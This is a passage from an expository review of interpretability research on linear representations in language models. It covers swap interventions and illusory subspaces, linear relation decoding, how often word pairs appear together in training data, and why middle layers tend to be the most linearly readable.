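A swap avoids the need to choose how much of a direction to add. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and replaces one activation vector's component along a direction with the other's. For a direction v of length 1, the new vector is

h₁ + (v·h₂ − v·h₁)v

If v encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a swap between a singular and a plural sentence should change the verb. Researchers can also use training to find the direction, or the subspace of several dimensions, that makes the swap work best.

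Such a search can find the wrong direction, as Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A layer with three numbers is enough to demonstrate this. Let c be a concept with the value +1 or −1, let the layer hold (c, 0, c), and let the output be twice the second number plus the third. The network then uses only the third number to pass on c:

| Activation vector | Values | Output |
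|---|---|---|
| First input, c = −1 | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second input, c = +1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First input after a swap along the third number | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| After a swap along the first number | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| After a swap along the second number | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| After a swap along (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

The first number varies with the concept but does not affect the output, while the second affects the output but is dormant because it never varies. Swapping along either one alone therefore has no effect. Swapping along their sum uses the variation in the first number to activate the second, and the output changes exactly as predicted. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores the concept along (1, 1, 0).

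In a reply, Wu and colleagues (2024) objected that sensible explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

A direction that the network really uses can be split into a disconnected part and a dormant part, so such a split does not by itself make a direction illusory. Suppose a layer holds (2c, −c) and the output is the sum of the two numbers, which is c. The concept's vector, (2, −1), equals 5/3 × (1, −1), which has no effect on the output, plus 1/3 × (1, 2), along which the activations never vary. These two parts are not at right angles, unlike those in the table.

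A better check is whether the network could produce the altered vector from some input. In the two-number layer, a swap along (2, −1) gives exactly the other input's vector. The misleading swap in the table sets the second number to 1, a value that no input produces.

### Why the map has to be restricted

Researchers also use swaps to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They specify the algorithm's intermediate variables, look for a map that assigns each variable to a part of the activation vector, and check whether swapping that part has the same effect as swapping the variable in the algorithm. The map is usually linear, so it can only rotate or stretch the activation space before selecting a subspace. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that arbitrary nonlinear maps can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

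A nonlinear map can compute a variable that the layer does not store. Suppose that a layer of the Othello network stores only m (whose disc it is) and t (whose turn it is). A nonlinear map could turn (m, t) into (m × t, t), swap the first number between two inputs, and convert the result back. The researcher would find a variable for the disc's colour that behaves perfectly under swaps, but only because the map multiplied m by t. A more flexible map could act as a lookup table, replacing each activation vector with one that happens to produce the required output, even in a network that had never learned the algorithm.

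A successful swap is therefore informative largely because the map must be linear. This restriction also limits what a failure can show, because linear swaps almost never worked in Csordás and colleagues' smallest recurrent networks, even though the networks clearly used the symbols they had stored. As a compromise, researchers can allow one specific nonlinear shape, such as a circle, and run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search succeeds there too, the map is too flexible.

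### What would settle the question for one concept

For a concept such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a convincing test would find the direction using one set of sentences, then use that same direction to switch the subject from singular to plural in new kinds of sentence. The predicted verb should change from "is" to "are", the altered vectors should resemble those the model normally produces, and unrelated predictions should stay much the same. Erasing the direction should leave the model able to predict the verb only from other clues, such as the nearest noun, while erasing random directions with as much variance should have little effect. Together, these results would show that the model uses the direction.

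To show that the model does not use the direction, researchers would have to swap it at every layer and position where a probe can read the subject's number, and find that the verb still agrees with the original subject. The model must then be getting the number from somewhere else. If the swap changed only some answers, as in Gemma, where 18% changed, the direction would be one of several sources.

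None of these results would explain why the direction exists. To test whether later layers shaped it, researchers need to train networks that read their vectors differently, as Csordás and colleagues did.

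## Which concepts and layers are most linear, and which explanation predicts it

Existing models allow useful comparisons without the expense of retraining. Within a single model, some concepts are much easier to read with a linear probe than others, and the best layer for reading them is often in the middle. A good explanation of linear structure should predict these differences.

### One linear map for a whole relation

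A fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" links a subject (France) to an object (Paris) through a relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single linear map could stand in for everything a language model does between reading the subject and naming the object. Let s be the activation vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and let o be the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. The proposed shortcut is

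o ≈ βWs + b

with the same W and b for every subject. For each of eight example subjects, the researchers calculated the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how small changes in s affect o. W is the average of the eight matrices, and b is the average of what they leave unexplained. The Jacobians underestimated how much o differs between subjects, so the factor β (2.25 for the model GPT-J) makes the map steeper.

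Apart from a normalisation step, the score of each possible answer is then a weighted sum of the entries of s, plus a constant. The map is therefore equivalent to a set of linear probes, one per answer, derived from the network's own computation instead of from labels. Adding the same vector to every subject, as in the king–queen analogy, reproduced the model's answers less often than the map did.

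Hernandez and colleagues used two scores. *Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the map and the model give the same top token. *Causality* is how often changing s makes the model name a chosen different object. The researchers calculated each change by inverting W. In one example, the change made GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations and counted only facts that the model got right. For countries and capitals, GPT-J's faithfulness was 84% to 87%, depending on the wording of the prompt, and its causality was 92% to 94%. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness. GPT-J named all the capitals it was tested on but fewer than a third of the executives. The faithfulness score excludes the executives it missed, so ignorance alone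 doesn't explain the low result.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many names of people and companies for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. But the number of answers is not an obstacle in itself, because in 4,096 dimensions some linear map can send each of a few hundred linearly independent company vectors to the right executive. The difficulty is that a map derived from eight companies must also work for the others, and it can do so only if their vectors already contain the answers in a form the map can extract. The same is true of capitals, so we need to know why the vector for "France" contains "Paris" in such a form when a company's vector does not contain its executive that way.

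### How often the two names occur together

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training text. They took 24 factual relations from the same collection and three models with public training data (OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J). For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object, across about two trillion tokens. They also derived maps at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to two trillion.

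A causality score above 0.9 counted as nearly perfect linearity. On average, relations passed this mark once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training text, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to tell. Relations with frequent pairs usually had good linear maps even at early checkpoints, so how often the pairs have appeared in training seems to matter more than how long training has run.

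Models can recall some rare facts accurately even when a single linear map does not capture them well. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the linear map for this relation had a causality score of only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions without retraining models on altered text. Frequent pairs differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, models recall them better, and in the fully trained model a relation's accuracy was on average within 11 percentage points of its causality score. The correlation between frequency and causality was 0.82 for the factual relations but only 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit.

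Linear structure doesn't always depend on the words in a pair appearing together. Word analogies still held when Chiang and colleagues deleted the sentences containing both words. But a model may be unable to learn a country's capital without sentences that name both the country and the city.

### What the subject's vector already contains

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues tested a different predictor on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026). They put each subject into the phrase "… is known for", which mentions no relation. They then subtracted the vectors of other subjects of the same type, such as other countries, and used averaged Jacobians to turn the result into a score for every token. If "Paris" ranks high for France even though the phrase does not ask about capitals, France's vector already makes that answer prominent.

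Across 28 relations, this ranking predicted faithfulness better than counts from the training text did:

| Predictor | Correlation with causality in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B (Merullo and colleagues) | Correlation with faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B (Rohweder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the subject | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Frequency of the object | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Frequency of both together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
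| Prominence of the answer without the relation | – | 0.74 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the studies used different outcomes, relations and kinds of correlation. The newer figures are also imprecise because they come from only 28 relations. A rough 95% range is 0.10 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.46 and 0.50 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.74. Prominence had correlations of 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. The simpler method of applying the unembedding directly to the subject's vector predicted faithfulness at least as well in three of the seven models.

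For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, Rohweder and colleagues also combined the constant b from the capital map with the term βWs from the largest-city map. This hybrid gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original capital map did, while the constant alone gave none. This suggests that b specifies which fact to retrieve and that the subject's vector supplies the candidates. The evidence is limited, because the researchers tried only two pairs of relations, and capitals and largest cities are closely related.

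Some of the variation between relations comes from the test, which checks only the first token of an answer. When OLMo-3-7B was asked where 91 people studied, 54 of its answers began with "University", so a map could score well by repeating that word. Ambiguous names may also be one reason, besides rarity, why maps work badly for stars. For example, the star name "rho01 Cnc" brought up words about computer-controlled machining (CNC).

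### A rule of commonness and usefulness

Frequency alone can't fully predict which concepts are most linear if training also favours concepts that help the model predict text. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (ICML 2026) derives a rule that combines frequency and usefulness. The rule assumes a fixed list of interactions (combinations of input properties) and a layer too narrow to keep them all. Under next-token cross-entropy, the layer preferentially keeps interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the interactions are at right angles, an interaction's priority depends on its frequency multiplied by its usefulness.

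Suppose that one interaction occurs in 10% of texts and reduces the loss by 0.05 when it does, while another occurs in 0.1% of texts and reduces the loss by 2. Averaged over all texts, the first reduces the loss by 0.005 and the second by 0.002. A layer with room for only one should keep the first, even though the second is 40 times as useful when it occurs.

When the interactions are not at right angles, the rule selects a subspace rather than individual interactions. This choice does not depend on the coordinates used, so the rule does not predict that concepts will line up with single neurons.

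The paper tests the rule in controlled synthetic settings, in transformers trained for the purpose, and in pretrained language models. In all three, the directions the theory selected became the most linearly readable. In the controlled settings, changing activation vectors along those directions also altered the model's behaviour most effectively, with the least effect on anything else.

Such settings let researchers vary how common and how useful an interaction is, which they cannot do with a finished language model. But the rule concerns what a narrow layer keeps, so it does not explain how OLMo-7B recalls constellations for which the linear map usually fails. The model may encode them nonlinearly, or may retrieve them only after it has read the relation.

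### Why the middle layers often work best

The theorems about next-token training apply only to the last layer, but experiments often find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues survey several examples. In the Othello network, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer. In a language model with 28 layers, probes and interventions for six properties, including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, worked best at the 15th. For sentiment, probes and interventions worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the end.

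Skean and colleagues (2025) used information theory, geometry and measures of stability to explain why middle layers often give better general-purpose representations than the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that this does not explain why those representations should be *linear*. If a middle layer simply contains more information about sentiment, linear and nonlinear probes should both do better there.

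Comparing linear and nonlinear probes at each layer would help separate how much information a layer holds from how linearly it holds it. In the Othello network, for example, linear probes for black and white did better at the best layer than at the first, but nonlinear probes improved far more. A linear probe's score can therefore rise while the amount of information it misses also grows.

An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues suggests why linear readability declines in later layers. For the sport a person plays, GPT-J's map worked well from layer 7 to layer 17 and then quickly got worse. In a prompt like "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the token after "Messi" is "plays", so the last layers at "Messi" are used to predict that word, and the sport is no longer needed there. When the researchers removed the words in between, so that the sport came directly after the name, the map kept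 improving in the later layers.

This resolves part of the conflict between theory and experiment. The theorems concern concepts that distinguish possible next tokens, but a probe may test for a concept that the model won't use until several words later. Keeping such a concept in the last layer would do little to help predict the next token. However, the prompt experiment covers only one relation, and it doesn't explain why the concept is linear in the middle layers.

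The argument that later layers read weighted sums offers a possible explanation, because many layers and attention heads may still need the concept at that stage. Yang and colleagues' depth law instead predicts that parallelism keeps rising towards the output when the targets are more parallel than the inputs. A decline near the end would fit that law only if the final targets depend less consistently on the concept, as may happen when the next word is "plays".

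### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations with the observations. Some of the predictions are inferences from an explanation, not results its supporters have derived. A dagger (†) marks predictions that were not directly tested in the research discussed so far.

| Explanation | Rare concepts | Middle layers | Untrained networks | Nonlinear output head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
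| High dimensions | As readable as common ones, given equally many labels † | Readable wherever the information survives | Readable, given enough labels | No difference |
| Superposition | More overlap with other concepts, or no direction at all | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Later layers read weighted sums | Linear if several later parts of the network use them † | Linear while later parts still need the concept † | No added linear structure | Last layer may be nonlinear |
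| Training objective | Less readable unless very useful | Proofs do not apply | Steps for a concept not yet parallel † | Proofs do not apply |
| Structure of the data | Less regular, because the word statistics are noisier | No general prediction for vectors that depend on context | Readable where the input already has the structure | Steps need not be parallel † |
| Reuse across contexts | Less parallel if few contexts use them † | Parallelism rises towards the output if the targets are more parallel than the inputs | No added parallelism † | No prediction |
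| Observed so far | Relation maps often fail for rare pairs | Probes and interventions often work best here | Probes do well when the words nearly determine the concept, and worse otherwise | In one small task, a linear probe succeeded in some runs and failed in others |

The failures for rare pairs are only weak evidence against the high-dimensional explanation, because a relation map comes from eight examples, while a probe may have thousands of labels. A fair test would be to fit probes for rare and common concepts with the same number of labels. Several other explanations predict that rare concepts are harder to read. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could add the same facts equally often to the training text of several models, but vary how much the facts help to predict later words and how many kinds of sentence require them.

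Untrained networks are a better test of the high-dimensional explanation than of the others. In most of the others, linear structure comes from training, so they make similar predictions for untrained networks.

The nonlinear output head is the most direct test of the argument about later layers, but the only result comes from the modular-division experiment. Saurez and colleagues changed only the final readout, so even if their experiment were repeated in a large language model, the network would still read its middle layers linearly. Testing the argument in those layers would require changing how the layers inside the network read the residual stream.
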